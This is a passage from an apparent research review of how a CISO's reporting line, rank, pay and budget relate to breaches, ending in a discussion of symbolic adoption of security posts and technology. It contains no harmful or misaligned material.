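### The case for staying close to IT

The IT department does most of the security work. Its staff install patches, close old accounts and rebuild servers, and a CISO who reports to the CIO hears about their plans early. If a patch requires taking the payment system offline for a night, a CIO in charge of both departments can order it after one conversation. When the CISO reports to the general counsel instead, two executives have to negotiate, and any disagreement goes to a chief executive who probably understands the patch less well than either of them.

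Moving the CISO up also does not remove the conflict of interest, because chief executives want new products and more data too. Fortune (2024) reports that CISOs may be holding themselves back from more prominent roles by focusing on saying "stop", which chief executives dislike hearing when they want to start a new venture. But after the move, the person who decides will answer for the cost of a breach as well as the cost of delay.

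Some companies, most often in finance, have the CISO report to the chief risk officer. According to TechTarget's *Why the ideal CISO reporting structure is highest level*, this works only if the company already has a mature risk programme and the chief risk officer reports directly to the chief executive. Otherwise, a CISO who moves out of IT gets a boss with little more influence than the previous one.

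Adding an informal second reporting line may achieve much of what changing the CISO's formal one would. Hildreth reports from the IANS and Artico survey that dotted-line responsibility is often at least as important as the formal line. A CISO who works for the CIO but meets the audit committee alone each quarter has a way to pass on bad news. Most of the studies below would still classify that person as dependent on IT.

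### Independence and internal audit

The study most relevant to independence is about the CISO's relationship with internal audit. Auditors need technical help to test security controls, and CISOs need allies whose standing does not depend on the IT department.

In *Internal Audit's Contribution to the Effectiveness of Information Security (Part 1)*, Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues (2014) interviewed auditors and security staff at four organisations, then surveyed security professionals in many industries. One manager described the usual relationship as "a game of cat and mouse", in which auditors try to catch IT staff out and IT staff try to keep things from them. Where relations were good, security staff used the auditors to help persuade colleagues. One manager said that colleagues who ignored the security team usually gave way once an auditor in a suit explained the problem.

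In the survey, security professionals rated their relationship with auditors higher when the auditors knew about security and reviewed it often. Those with better relationships also gave more favourable accounts of how incidents, audit findings and overall security had changed over three years. But these were the opinions of people judging their own department.

The same researchers later replaced the opinions with objective measures. *The Influence of a Good Relationship* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018) found that relations between the two departments were better where the CISO reported independently of IT and where top management gave security more support. Where relations were better, the organisation reported more internal control weaknesses and cases of non-compliance, and detected more security incidents, both before and after they had caused material harm.

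Steinbart and colleagues report more control weaknesses when the security chief is independent, and they treat the higher counts as a sign of effective security. They reason that weaknesses exist whether or not anyone reports them, and that a company can repair only those it knows about. Gao's review of the study instead describes the result as fewer weaknesses, which would make independence look like a way to fix bad controls.

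This casts some doubt on one of the firmer results in the breach literature. Kwon found fewer reported weaknesses in IT controls at companies with a technology executive on the top management team, and counted that as a success. But if good auditing raises the number of reported weaknesses, a low number can also mean that the auditing was poor. External auditors reviewed the companies' assessments, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

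The incident counts can also be read in more than one way. Catching more intrusions before they do harm is good, but the number discovered after the harm was done also rose. It should have fallen if the organisations were only catching the same intrusions earlier. Perhaps they had been suffering harm without noticing it, which is the detection effect again. Organisations under heavier attack may also build closer ties between the two departments. In any case, a board that moves its CISO out of IT should expect the company's record to look worse at first.

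Steinbart and colleagues link the CISO's reporting line only indirectly to the problems an organisation finds, through the quality of the relationship between its security and internal audit teams. A company that takes risk seriously may both give its CISO independence and hire good auditors. If so, moving the CISO alone would achieve less than the study suggests.

More frequent meetings may also improve the relationship between internal audit and information security, and a company can arrange them without changing its organisation chart. In a 2025 survey reported in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Natural Allies*, 75% of 392 respondents called the relationship effective or very effective, and 5% called it ineffective or worse. Ratings were higher where the two departments met more often.

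### Reporting lines and profit

A separate essay in Gao's dissertation examines reporting lines at S&P 1500 companies outside the IT industry from 2016 to 2020. Gao identified each CISO's boss using TheOfficialBoard, a database of organisation charts, and separated CISOs who report to the head of IT from those who report to anyone else, such as the finance chief or the chief executive. Gao measured what he or she calls security awareness by counting security-related words in executives' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls and comparing the count with the industry median. The outcome was operating income in the following quarter, also relative to the industry.

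On average, more talk of security was associated with lower income (coefficient −0.235, standard error 0.107). Gao's explanation is that companies alert to threats spend more on protection and slow their staff down with extra checks, and that some are still paying for a recent incident. The size of the link depended on whom the CISO reported to.

| CISO's position | Share of company-quarters | Coefficient of security awareness | Implied change in income when executives go from no mention of security to one |
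|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the head of IT | 2.9% | −1.526 | 65% lower |
| Reports to someone outside IT | 1.8% | +0.263 | 20% higher |
| No CISO recorded | 95.3% | −0.196 | 13% lower |

The last column treats Gao's word count as a logarithm, which it appears to be, since its largest value, 4.205, is the natural logarithm of 67. Going from no mention to one raises the logarithm of one plus the count by 0.693. Multiplying that by −1.526 gives −1.06, and e to the power −1.06 is 0.35, which means income is 65% lower. It is hard to believe that having the CISO report to the head of IT would make a single mention of security on an earnings call go with a loss of about two-thirds of a company's income. Gao interprets the average coefficient as 23.5% less income for 1% more awareness, but with both quantities in logarithms the figure is about 0.24%.

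The estimates are probably oddly sized because the samples are small. CISOs outside IT account for about 230 company-quarters, or about twelve companies followed for five years, and CISOs under IT for about 380, or nineteen companies. The difference between the two groups (1.789, standard error 0.901) is barely significant at the 5% level, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 3.56. Companies with no recorded CISO, which must include many whose CISO was missing from the database, also resemble those with a CISO outside IT more than those with a CISO under it. The result therefore depends on the small group of companies with a CISO under IT, which differs from the rest. Among IT companies, Gao found no significant difference by reporting line.

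Even a precise version of this result would not be direct evidence about breaches. Gao suggests that a boss outside IT balances the security budget against the company's other goals and chooses measures that disrupt work less. That could protect income by avoiding wasteful controls, with no loss of security, or by skipping needed controls, which might lead to a costly breach years later. Operating income in the next quarter would look the same in both cases.

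### Whether one line suits every company

Gao found the opposite pattern for chief digital officers, who lead a company's move to digital products and processes. More talk of digital transformation was associated with a higher market value relative to book value, but this link was weaker when the chief digital officer reported outside IT (interaction −0.558, p below 0.05). Gao concludes that the reporting line should depend on the job. A digital officer needs the IT department's help to build things, while a CISO needs someone to weigh security against the rest of the business.

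Research on CIOs suggests that the reporting line should also fit the company's strategy. A study by Banker and colleagues (2011), which Gao reviews, used data from 1990 to 1993 and from 2006. CIOs tended to report to the chief executive in companies that competed by offering distinctive products, and to the finance chief in companies that competed on low cost. Companies whose reporting line matched their strategy later performed better on share returns and cash flow.

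Other studies in Gao's review favour reporting to the chief executive more generally. Aljazzaf and colleagues (2019) found an advantage for CIOs who do so in both large and small companies and across different industries. Vincent and colleagues (2017) found that IT risk management was more mature when the CIO reported to the chief executive. That finding is closer to a CISO's concerns, though maturity doesn't measure the number of breaches.

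These findings don't necessarily apply to CISOs, because a CIO's work affects sales and costs, which differ with strategy, while a CISO's work mostly prevents losses. But Banker and colleagues' result complicates any simple comparison of CISOs by reporting line. If companies choose the reporting line to suit their strategy, a researcher who compares CISOs under the chief executive with CISOs under the CIO is also comparing companies with different strategies.

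### New posts and old ones

Karanja and Rosso searched news archives for press releases announcing CISO hires between 2010 and 2014, and checked them against company reports and organisation charts. They found 55 hires, 44 of them from outside the company, and the yearly number rose from 4 to 19. Of the 55 CISOs, 27 reported to the chief executive, 16 to the CIO, and 9 to someone else. The reporting line of the other 3 was unclear.

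Security chiefs were more likely to report to the chief executive when their post was new. Among hires into new posts, 20 reported to the chief executive and 6 to the CIO. Among replacements, 6 reported to the chief executive and 10 to the CIO. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap this wide would arise in about one in a hundred samples (p = 0.011). Karanja and Rosso explain the difference politically, arguing that it is easier to create a post at a high rank than to take an existing one away from the executive who controls it.

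The age of the post is another possible explanation. Companies that created the post early did so when security was customarily part of IT, and it stayed there. The data cover each company at only one point in time, so they cannot show whether posts created under the chief executive are later moved down into the IT department. The sample is also not typical, because companies announce senior appointments more often than junior ones. This helps explain why 49% of these CISOs reported to the chief executive, while surveys from that period and later usually found a far lower share.

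Comparing outcomes by reporting line is difficult because a CISO who reports to the chief executive is more likely to be new, and perhaps to have arrived after a breach, with a fresh budget and the board's attention. If the company does better over the next two years, any of these may be the reason, rather than the reporting line. Karanja and Rosso did not measure breaches, and they leave the question of whether hiring a CISO improved security for later research.

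### The claim about downtime and losses

Advocates of independence often say that companies whose CISO reports to the CIO have 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reports to the chief executive. The figures come from the 2014 *Global State of Information Security Survey*, which the consulting firm PwC ran with the magazines CSO and CIO, with more than 9,000 respondents. CSO Online's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014) cited them in a dispute over Target, the American retailer, which created a CISO post after a huge breach in 2013 and put it under the CIO, against the usual pattern for new posts. John Pescatore, a security analyst, had said there was "zero real-world correlation" between that arrangement and the quality of security, and the article offered the survey as proof that he was wrong.

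He was wrong about the correlation, at least in this survey. According to the article, the previous year's edition showed a similar pattern, and losses were also lower when the security chief reported to almost any other senior executive. But this correlation is weak evidence that the reporting line caused the difference, and the survey has several faults.

The comparison does not adjust for company size. Hitch Partners found that small companies are much more likely to have the CISO report to the chief executive, and large companies lose more money in an incident because they have more to lose. Suppose that small companies lose an average of $1 million a year and large ones $3 million, regardless of whom the CISO reports to. If large companies make up 20% of the group reporting to the chief executive and 52% of the group reporting to the CIO, average losses are $1.40 million in the first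 group and $2.04 million in the second. That is a 46% difference, even though the reporting line has no effect in this example.

The groups being compared may also overlap. Veltsos (2018), writing for IBM, noticed that the shares in a later edition of the PwC survey add up to 123%: 40% of security chiefs reported to the chief executive, 27% to the board, 24% to the CIO, 17% to a chief security officer and 15% to a chief privacy officer. PwC had not published the questions, but Veltsos concluded that respondents probably counted dotted-line reporting as well as direct reporting. If the 2014 edition asked the question in the same way, one company could belong to both groups. Veltsos contrasts the results with a Ponemon Institute survey in which 50% reported to the CIO and only 4% to the chief executive.

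Respondents estimated their own downtime and losses, which probably introduces an error in the opposite direction. If an independent CISO finds more incidents, as Steinbart and colleagues' results suggest, companies with one will report more losses than before, and the true gap could be wider than 46%. We can't tell which error is larger without the survey's data. The figures are a poor reason to reorganise a company, but they justify studying the question with proper adjustment for size and industry.

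Forrester similarly claims that companies whose CISO reports to the chief executive or board have fewer breaches. At those companies, 19% of security decision-makers estimated three to five breaches, compared with 29% where the CISO reported into IT. But that range excludes companies with fewer than three breaches as well as those with more than five, so a smaller share could mean better or worse security. Where the CISO reported to another senior executive, usually the chief risk officer, the share was 27%, almost the same as under IT. If independence from IT reduced breaches, this figure should have been close to 19%. Companies whose CISO reports to the chief executive therefore seem to differ from the others in more than the CISO's distance from the CIO.

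### What company filings have added since 2024

The SEC's disclosure rule lets researchers look for the CISO's boss in annual reports instead of relying on whoever answers a survey. The largest simple count, in Material Incidents' newsletter *CISO Reporting Structure*, drew on about 3,500 annual reports. A CISO led the security programme in 830 of them, but only 432 of those reports named the CISO's boss. Nearly 40% of these 432 CISOs reported to the CIO, and another 31% reported to a chief executive, chief risk officer or chief technology officer. Almost all of those who reported to a chief risk officer worked in finance.

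The true share of CISOs who report to the CIO could be anywhere from about 21% to about 68%, depending on how many do so at the 398 companies that named no superior. These omissions are probably not random, since a company has more reason to mention that its CISO reports to the chief executive than that the CISO reports to the CIO. The SEC asks companies to describe management's role and expertise in handling cyber risk, and Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that companies' answers partly follow what their peers write.

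The filings also show little overall change in reporting lines. In CSO Online's count for the top 200 companies, about 49 security chiefs reported to the CIO in 2024 and about 48 in 2025. Companies could have moved in opposite directions and left the totals steady, but if few companies change the reporting line, researchers will have few cases for comparing the same company before and after a change.

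The unfinished study by Varghese and Bui, which uses a language model to read the filings, has the most promising design so far. It tests whether independence helps a capable CISO build a stronger response. That is more realistic than expecting the reporting line to have an effect by itself, since an independent but incompetent CISO presumably wouldn't help. But companies that simply write fuller filings may score well on both independence and response. And because the study measures only what happens after a breach, it could show that companies with independent CISOs recover better, but not that they have fewer breaches.

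## Do authority, pay and budget make a difference?

A CISO who reports to the chief executive may still lack the authority to delay a product or the money to hire staff. Researchers have tried to measure that power through rank, pay and budget, but have learned little about its effect on breaches. The most convincing result is that universities with centralized control of IT tend to have fewer breaches, but it concerns IT departments in general rather than CISOs. The effects of pay and budgets are harder to assess because companies change both after an attack.

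### Rank and knowledge of the industry

The best evidence that a CISO's rank matters is still Gao's finding that companies produced about 8% more patents (95% interval 0.4% to 17%) with a CISO in the top management team, but no more with a security manager in middle management. Gao added one to each company's quarterly patent count before taking logarithms, so for a company with one patent a quarter, the estimate means roughly two extra patents every three years.

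Rank seems to have helped most when the CISO already knew the company's industry. Gao classed CISOs as specialists if an above-average share of their earlier jobs had been in that industry. Having a specialist in the top team was associated with about 15% more patents (coefficient 0.147, standard error 0.060), and having a generalist with a statistically insignificant 4.5% more. A direct comparison favoured specialists, but only at the 10% significance level. Generalists did better in stable industries, where few companies enter or leave. Gao estimates that their benefit disappears once the companies entering and leaving each year equal about 18% of the industry, compared with an average of 12%.

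Gao explains this by arguing that specialists already know the industry's security rules and usual threats, so they can avoid restricting colleagues more than necessary. Formal security training can't explain much, because only 16 of the 418 CISOs in the data had any. Patents also fell after a CISO left the top team.

None of this establishes that senior CISOs prevent breaches. Gao suggests that companies with and without a CISO in the top team may run similar amounts of risk, and that the CISO helps by steering that risk towards worthwhile projects. If so, patents would rise but breaches might not fall. In the dissertation, Gao found no sign that CISOs helped by making new technology easier to adopt, but the later journal article, *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams*, lists this among its three explanations, with cloud computing and big data as examples. A company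 that moves to the cloud sooner because its CISO has made the move acceptable may gain patents but also expose more data.

### Central control of IT

Universities are a better test of authority because they differ widely in who makes IT decisions. In some, a central office chooses the systems and sets the rules, while in others each faculty buys and runs its own. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, followed 504 American higher-education institutions for four years and found fewer breaches where IT decisions were centralised. The difference was larger at universities with more varied systems, and most pronounced at public universities and those that do more research.

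Maryland Smith's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), a summary from the researchers' business school, gives two reasons. A single department can rarely afford a security specialist, but a central office can employ one for all departments. A central office that learns of a weakness in one department can also warn the others and fix it throughout the university. Both advantages should grow with the variety of systems, as the results suggest.

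The detection effect probably makes this result stronger. A central office should hear of incidents that a department would otherwise have dealt with quietly, which would raise the number of recorded incidents, but Liu and colleagues found fewer. The main doubt is about which universities centralise. Faculties with valuable research data and powerful professors may be more likely to keep control of their own computers, and they would attract more attacks under any arrangement.

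There is similar evidence from business. Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer (2025), in *Data Breach Risk of IT Heterogeneity and IT Centrality in Multi-Branch Corporations*, compared 456 American corporations and found a lower risk of a breach where a corporation's IT staff were concentrated rather than scattered among its branches. The difference was larger in corporations that owned more equipment. But concentrated staff are only a rough sign of concentrated authority, since a head office can give orders to scattered staff.

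Neither study looked at CISOs. Centralisation gives the head of IT the power to impose a change on every department. A CISO who leaves the IT department to gain independence from the CIO may lose part of that power, unless the company gives the CISO the right to issue such orders directly. An earlier version of the university study, Liu, Huang and Lucas's *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing*, also found fewer breaches at universities that hired outside firms to handle their security, after correcting for the universities' having chosen to do so. Outside firms have no authority over professors, so expertise may account for some of the benefit that Liu, Huang and Lucas attribute to central control.

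### Laws that prescribe the officer's powers

The law requires some financial companies to give their CISO certain powers. New York's cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and other financial companies took effect in 2017, and the state tightened it in 2023. It requires every covered company except the smallest to name a CISO, who must report to the board in writing at least once a year. The CISO and the company's highest-ranking executive must both sign an annual compliance statement to the regulator. The board must confirm that management has allocated enough resources to security.

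The federal Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses outside banking, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. Since 2023 it has required them to put a "qualified individual" in charge of security. That person must also report to the board in writing, unless the business holds data on fewer than 5,000 consumers.

Both laws give the officer one power that colleagues can't override. Companies must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, unless the officer approves an equally secure substitute in writing. Beyond that, the laws mostly prescribe duties. Neither lets the officer set the security budget or stop a product, and both allow a company to fill the post with an outside contractor.

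It would be hard to isolate the effect of these provisions on breaches, even by comparing New York's financial companies with similar ones elsewhere, before and after 2017. The same regulation requires technical measures such as encryption, which could reduce breaches whoever was in charge. It also requires companies to notify the regulator of serious incidents within 72 hours, which would increase the number on record.

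### Pay before a breach

Pay can motivate executives and give outsiders some idea of their influence, and Kwon uses it in both ways. Breaches depend partly on what attackers do, so a bonus tied to results can punish technology executives for bad luck. That is a reason to pay them mainly through salary. Within one company, however, the same luck affects all the executives, so giving technology executives more incentive pay (bonuses, shares and options) than their colleagues get can reward their own effort.

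The published study by Kwon and colleagues supports both ideas. Companies were less likely to suffer a breach when their technology executive had a higher salary, and also when that executive's incentive pay was higher relative to other executives'. In Kwon's dissertation, these technology executives averaged $425,000 in salary and $676,000 in incentive pay, and other executives' incentive pay was about 23% higher.

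The estimated effect is too large to believe. Kwon measures the pay gap as the technology executive's incentive pay minus the other executives' average, divided by the technology executive's incentive pay. The coefficient on this gap in the main model is −64.69. Suppose a technology executive has $500,000 in incentive pay and the other executives' average falls from $600,000 to $550,000. The gap moves from −0.2 to −0.1, which multiplies the estimated odds of a breach by e to the power −6.47, a 99.8% reduction.

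A small sample probably explains this. Only about a fifth of the companies in Kwon's study had a technology executive with pay data in the database. If that share was the same among breached companies, only about 45 of the 232 breaches were at companies with pay data. With so few cases, a handful of companies can produce an enormous coefficient. The direction of the effect may be right, but the estimate of its size isn't useful.

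An earlier version seems to contradict the result on the pay gap. In *Information Security Management and IT Executives in a Top Management Team*, a talk at Purdue University, Kwon (2009) reported that greater pay differences within the top team raised the probability of a breach. The two findings may be compatible because technology executives usually earn less than their colleagues. A wider spread of pay normally leaves them further behind, while the later measure counts only how far ahead they are. The results on turnover are harder to reconcile. In the talk, Kwon reported no significant link between breaches and the departure of technology executives, but in the dissertation, breaches were more likely after higher turnover (coefficient 1.15, standard error 0.34).

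Company size is less likely to explain this result than Kwon's result on the presence of technology executives. Large companies pay more and suffer more breaches, so leaving size out should make high pay look harmful. Kwon found the opposite.

### Pay after a breach

*Repeated data breaches and executive compensation* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also found that companies cut the chief executive's total pay after repeated breaches and raised that of other executives, mainly through non-cash incentives such as shares. The sample covered 1,484 executives, and the other executives' cash pay didn't change, according to *How repeat data breaches inform executive compensation*, a summary from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, where two of the researchers work. The researchers interpret the cuts as a penalty for the chief executive and the raises as an incentive for colleagues to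 improve security.

This makes Kwon's results harder to interpret, even though Kwon used pay from the year before each breach. Suppose a company suffers a breach in 2004, then raises its technology executive's pay and replaces its weakest systems in 2005. If it has no breach in 2006, the data will link that to the higher pay, though the new systems may be the reason. Conversely, if companies with repeated breaches raise pay and continue to be breached, high pay will look harmful. Zhang and colleagues studied all executives below the chief executive together, so their results don't show how much of the increase went to those in charge of technology.

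Researchers also disagree about chief executives. Warwick Business School's *Bosses more likely than rivals to receive pay rise after cyber attack* describes a study in which chief executives were no more likely to lose their jobs after a breach, and more likely to receive higher total and incentive pay several years later. At companies that hackers had not targeted, chief executives' average pay fell by more than $2 million a year over the same five years. The findings may differ because the Warwick researchers looked at breaches in general over several years, while Zhang and colleagues looked at companies that had suffered more than one breach.

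### Pay and telling investors

In a second essay of the dissertation, Gao examines whether pay affects how soon a company tells investors about a breach. American listed companies report important events to the SEC in a filing called an 8-K. Gao identified 769 companies that suffered a breach between 2008 and 2020 and found only 94 such filings about those breaches. The analysis covers the 725 companies with complete data. Gao measured the time from the first public report of the breach, for example in a state's records, to the company's 8-K. Most companies never filed one, so the study is as much about whether companies notify the SEC as about how fast they do.

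Companies that paid their technology executives more filed notice sooner (coefficient 0.121, standard error 0.055), and those that paid their other executives more filed later (−0.138, standard error 0.055). Because the study measures pay in logarithms, doubling the technology executives' pay raises the rate of filing by about 9%, and doubling the others' pay lowers it by about 9%. Gao instead reads the first coefficient as 13% faster notice for each 1% of extra pay, which doesn't account for the logarithms.

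Even that reading is doubtful, because most companies in the data have no recorded pay for a technology executive and are entered as zero. The logged pay figure averages 1.34, but it would be 7 for an executive earning $1.1 million, so roughly one observation in five includes a technology executive. The estimate therefore mainly compares companies that have a technology executive among their best-paid managers with companies that don't, and it implies that the first group files at about 2.3 times the rate of the second.

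Gao's explanation is that companies reward technology executives for fixing problems quickly, and that these executives don't sign the filing. Other executives' pay depends more on the share price, and the chief executive and finance chief can be personally liable for mistakes in the notice, so they have reason to wait. Gao also expected directors with ties to previously breached companies to affect the timing of the notice, and found that they delayed it. These directors may ask more questions before approving a notice.

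To deal with unmeasured differences between companies, Gao used living costs in each company's headquarters state as an instrument for pay, assuming that they affect pay but not disclosure. The estimate for technology executives rose to 3.518, about 29 times the original, and was significant only at the 10% level. This is the same kind of unlikely jump as in Gao's instrumented estimate for patents, and it adds little confidence.

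The SEC has since changed its rules, and listed companies must now file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning important enough to matter to investors. Executives still influence when a company makes that decision. If having a technology executive makes a company more likely to disclose breaches, studies that count breaches from SEC filings will find more of them at companies with such an executive, even where security is no worse.

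### What companies spend

The annual survey by IANS and Artico is the main source on security budgets. According to DIGIT (2025), average budget growth fell to 4% in 2025, half the rate of the year before, and the share of CISOs with any increase fell from 62% to 47%. Security's share of IT spending rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, then slipped to 10.9%. Nearly all of the 587 CISOs in IANS's *2025 Security Budget Benchmark Report* (2025) said their teams were short of staff, and they blamed the shortage for delayed and cancelled security projects. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) found that growth also slowed at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

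CISOs' pay has grown faster than their budgets. ASIS International's *More Money for More Problems* puts the pay rise at 6.7% in 2025. Raising a CISO's pay while holding back money for staff makes the job more attractive but no easier to do.

Surveys disagree on how much companies spend on security. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports a 2026 benchmark from RH-ISAC, a security association for retailers and hotels. RH-ISAC members spent 0.75% of revenue on security in 2025, up from 0.57%, and security took 5.8% of the IT budget, about half the share in the IANS survey. These figures are hard to reconcile with the benchmark's estimate that total IT spending was 3.9% of revenue, which would make security nearly a fifth of IT spending. Members may pay for some security outside the IT budget, or different members may have answered different questions.

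In a March 2026 survey of 302 CISOs by BCG (2026) and the research network GLG, the main expectation was that companies' adoption of AI would raise security spending for another one to two years before growth returned to normal.

### How much protection is worth buying

None of these surveys can show whether a budget is large enough. The best-known attempt to answer that is a model Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, which Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) call seminal in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*. In the model, a company decides how much to spend protecting information. Each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, so at some point the next dollar costs more than it saves. For the two families of curves Gordon and Loeb used to relate spending to breach risk, that point is never above 1/e, or about 37%,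 of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing.

A simple curve shows where the number comes from. If X is the expected loss without protection, and spending z reduces it to X times e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is, then total cost is z plus the remaining expected loss. Total cost is lowest when the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar, which gives z = ln(kX)/k. As a share of X, this is ln(kX)/(kX), which is never more than 1/e, the value it reaches when kX equals e.

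A company with a 10% yearly chance of a $20 million breach has an expected loss of $2 million a year, so it should spend at most $736,000 on security. If spending reduces risk at the rate that justifies that maximum, the chance of a breach falls to 3.7%, and the combined cost of security and remaining risk falls from $2 million to $1.47 million a year. The company should spend less if each dollar worked four times as well, because about $440,000 would already remove most of the risk, and also if each dollar worked half as well, because spending beyond about $450,000 would not pay for itself.

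The limit holds if each additional dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk as the previous dollar, or a smaller one. Security spending doesn't always work that way. Suppose a $1.5 million system would eliminate the company's $2 million expected loss, but anything cheaper would do nothing because attackers would use whatever gap remained. The company should buy the system, even though it costs 75% of the expected loss.

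The model also includes only the company's own losses. If customers' expected losses from a breach were another $3 million a year, the company's limit would stay at $736,000, while the limit based on everyone's losses would be $1.84 million. Hajizada and colleagues cite a 2001 paper in which Ross Anderson makes the general point that companies underinvest when others bear part of the cost. A CISO who asks for more than the company's own losses justify may therefore be right from the public's point of view but still be turned down.

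The limit is hard to apply to real budgets because nobody can observe what a company would lose without its security spending. A company with $1 billion in revenue that puts 0.75% of it into security spends $7.5 million a year. Under the model, that makes sense only if the company would otherwise lose at least $20 million a year. This could well be true, because a company with no security at all would suffer constant intrusions. Companies also have other reasons to spend. Hajizada and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which legal and contractual requirements frequently drove security investment, while companies learned only haphazardly what worked.

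### Attacks bring bigger defences

The same study by Hajizada and colleagues examined what organisations do after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. The researchers paired each of 102 American organisations that publicly disclosed such an attack in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that had reported no attack. They used a commercial database to identify the security products each organisation had installed in 2018 and 2022.

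| Average number covered | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 | Extra rise among the attacked (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions, out of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.47 (0.17) |
| Core product types, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 (0.19) |
| All product types, out of 12 | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.86 (0.41) |

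The five functions come from the US standards institute's framework, and the core types include firewalls and software that controls who may log in. Attacked organisations widened their protection more than the others on all three measures and moved towards the largest suppliers. Their total number of products also rose faster, but the difference was not statistically significant (1.51, standard error 0.93).

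The design compares changes rather than levels, which removes trends that affected both groups, such as the general growth in security products. It can't show whether the extra purchases were caused by the attack itself or by something that came with it, such as a new CISO or an insurer's demands. Products are also an imperfect measure of budgets, because a company can install software and never look at its warnings.

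The result means that a simple comparison will mislead researchers studying budgets. Organisations with more security products in 2022 were more likely to have suffered an attack in 2019 or 2020, which could be misread as evidence that the products invited attackers. In 2018, before the attacks, the future victims had about as many products as the others (2.43 and 2.46), which gives no sign that having more products kept attackers away. The sample is small, though, and the comparison could easily miss a difference of a quarter.

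However, Hajizada and colleagues cite a 2023 study, by three of them and another researcher, which found that organisations that adopted security products before an incident were less likely to suffer a breach. The benefit may depend on how digitalised the organisation is. In *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments*, Li, Yoo and Kettinger (2021) found that security spending reduced breaches at less digitalised American hospitals and increased them at highly digitalised ones.

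## When is the post only for show?

Symbolic adoption means creating a post or policy to win outside approval while daily practice stays the same. A company can appoint a CISO, announce the appointment and carry on as before, just as a hospital can install software that warns of intruders and assign nobody to read the warnings. Symbolic adoption may explain some of the mixed results on rank and spending, because a study that counts posts or products includes those that exist only for show.

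### Why a company might want a post it does not use

The idea comes from the sociology of organisations. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its posts, departments and policies) from the work people do each day. They argued that many posts and departments exist because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as things any responsible organisation has, whereas most theorists assumed that formal structure exists to coordinate the work. Having them makes it easier for an organisation to win money and trust, even if the posts and departments are ineffective, and lacking them makes it look negligent.

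One of their examples is workplace safety. An organisation needs safety rules, a safety department and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, and it needs the signs "regardless of their enforcement". Another is the economic analysis that nobody reads or believes. It reassures investors beforehand, and if the plan fails, managers can cite it as proof that they followed a prudent procedure. A CISO could likewise help a company avoid charges of negligence, reassure investors and show after a failure that it had followed a prudent procedure.

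Following official rules exactly often gets in the way of the work, so organisations let daily practice depart from the rules and rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspection. This can happen without anyone lying. A chief executive may sincerely believe that the new CISO is taking care of security and never check.

Meyer and Rowan expected such gaps mainly where results are hard to judge. A manufacturer's customers can inspect the product, but few people can measure what a school or a research department achieves, so outsiders ask whether it has the proper programmes and qualified staff. Security is especially hard to judge, because a company with no known breach may be well defended, lucky, or unaware of an intruder in its network. Investors and regulators have to go by what they can see, and a company can show them a named CISO for one salary.

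A CISO's high salary is weak evidence that the post is more than show. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that accountants value departments with no measurable output, such as safety departments, at the price their services fetch elsewhere. A CISO's pay likewise reflects what other companies pay for a CISO, which may have little to do with how much harm this CISO prevents.

### Hospitals with similar products and different results

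Meyer and Rowan's paper is an argument and contains no data on security. The closest thing to a test against breach records concerns security technology, not CISOs. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) compared symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm company's sticker in the window and no alarm. They followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted how many of ten kinds of security technology each one had, from antivirus software to fingerprint scanners. The average rose from 1.0 in 2005 to 4.6 in 2012. Breaches did not fall over the same period. The share of hospitals that had one was 0.2% in 2005 and 3.1% in 2012, with large swings in between.

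No record shows whether a hospital's staff use what it buys. Angst and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how each one's chance of a breach changed over the nine years. The model also allowed the effect of security technology to differ between the groups. They then tested which hospital traits were associated with each group.

Among the hospitals that Angst and colleagues call substantive adopters, more security technology was associated with fewer breaches over time. Among symbolic adopters, the technology was less effective and breaches became more likely. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious hospitals that were slow to take up new IT and belonged to small hospital groups. Angst and colleagues had predicted all of these traits. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters because of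 their open academic culture, but found the opposite.

The benefit disappears when averaged over all the hospitals. The researchers' university announced the study under the headline *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* (Roddel, 2018). The headline is true on average, but it would be bad advice for a hospital that trains its staff and builds the technology into its routines.

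The label "symbolic" is weak because Angst and colleagues inferred it from the outcome. Their model put hospitals in that group because of their breach records, so the group's poor record is partly a result of how the group was formed. The hospitals' traits are better evidence, since six of the seven matched predictions. But the traits also fit a simpler explanation, that a small, old hospital lacks the money to train people and replace ageing systems and has no particular wish to impress anyone. Angst and colleagues count lack of money as one of the causes of symbolic adoption. The difference matters to a regulator because a subsidy would help a hospital that lacks money but not one that is insincere about security.

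The study's count of 938 breaches also overstates the evidence because it includes some incidents more than once. When a hospital group suffered a breach, the researchers recorded one at every member hospital, reasoning that most groups share a patient index. Recorded breaches rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37 in 2007, probably because a few incidents covered whole groups.

### Appointments after a breach

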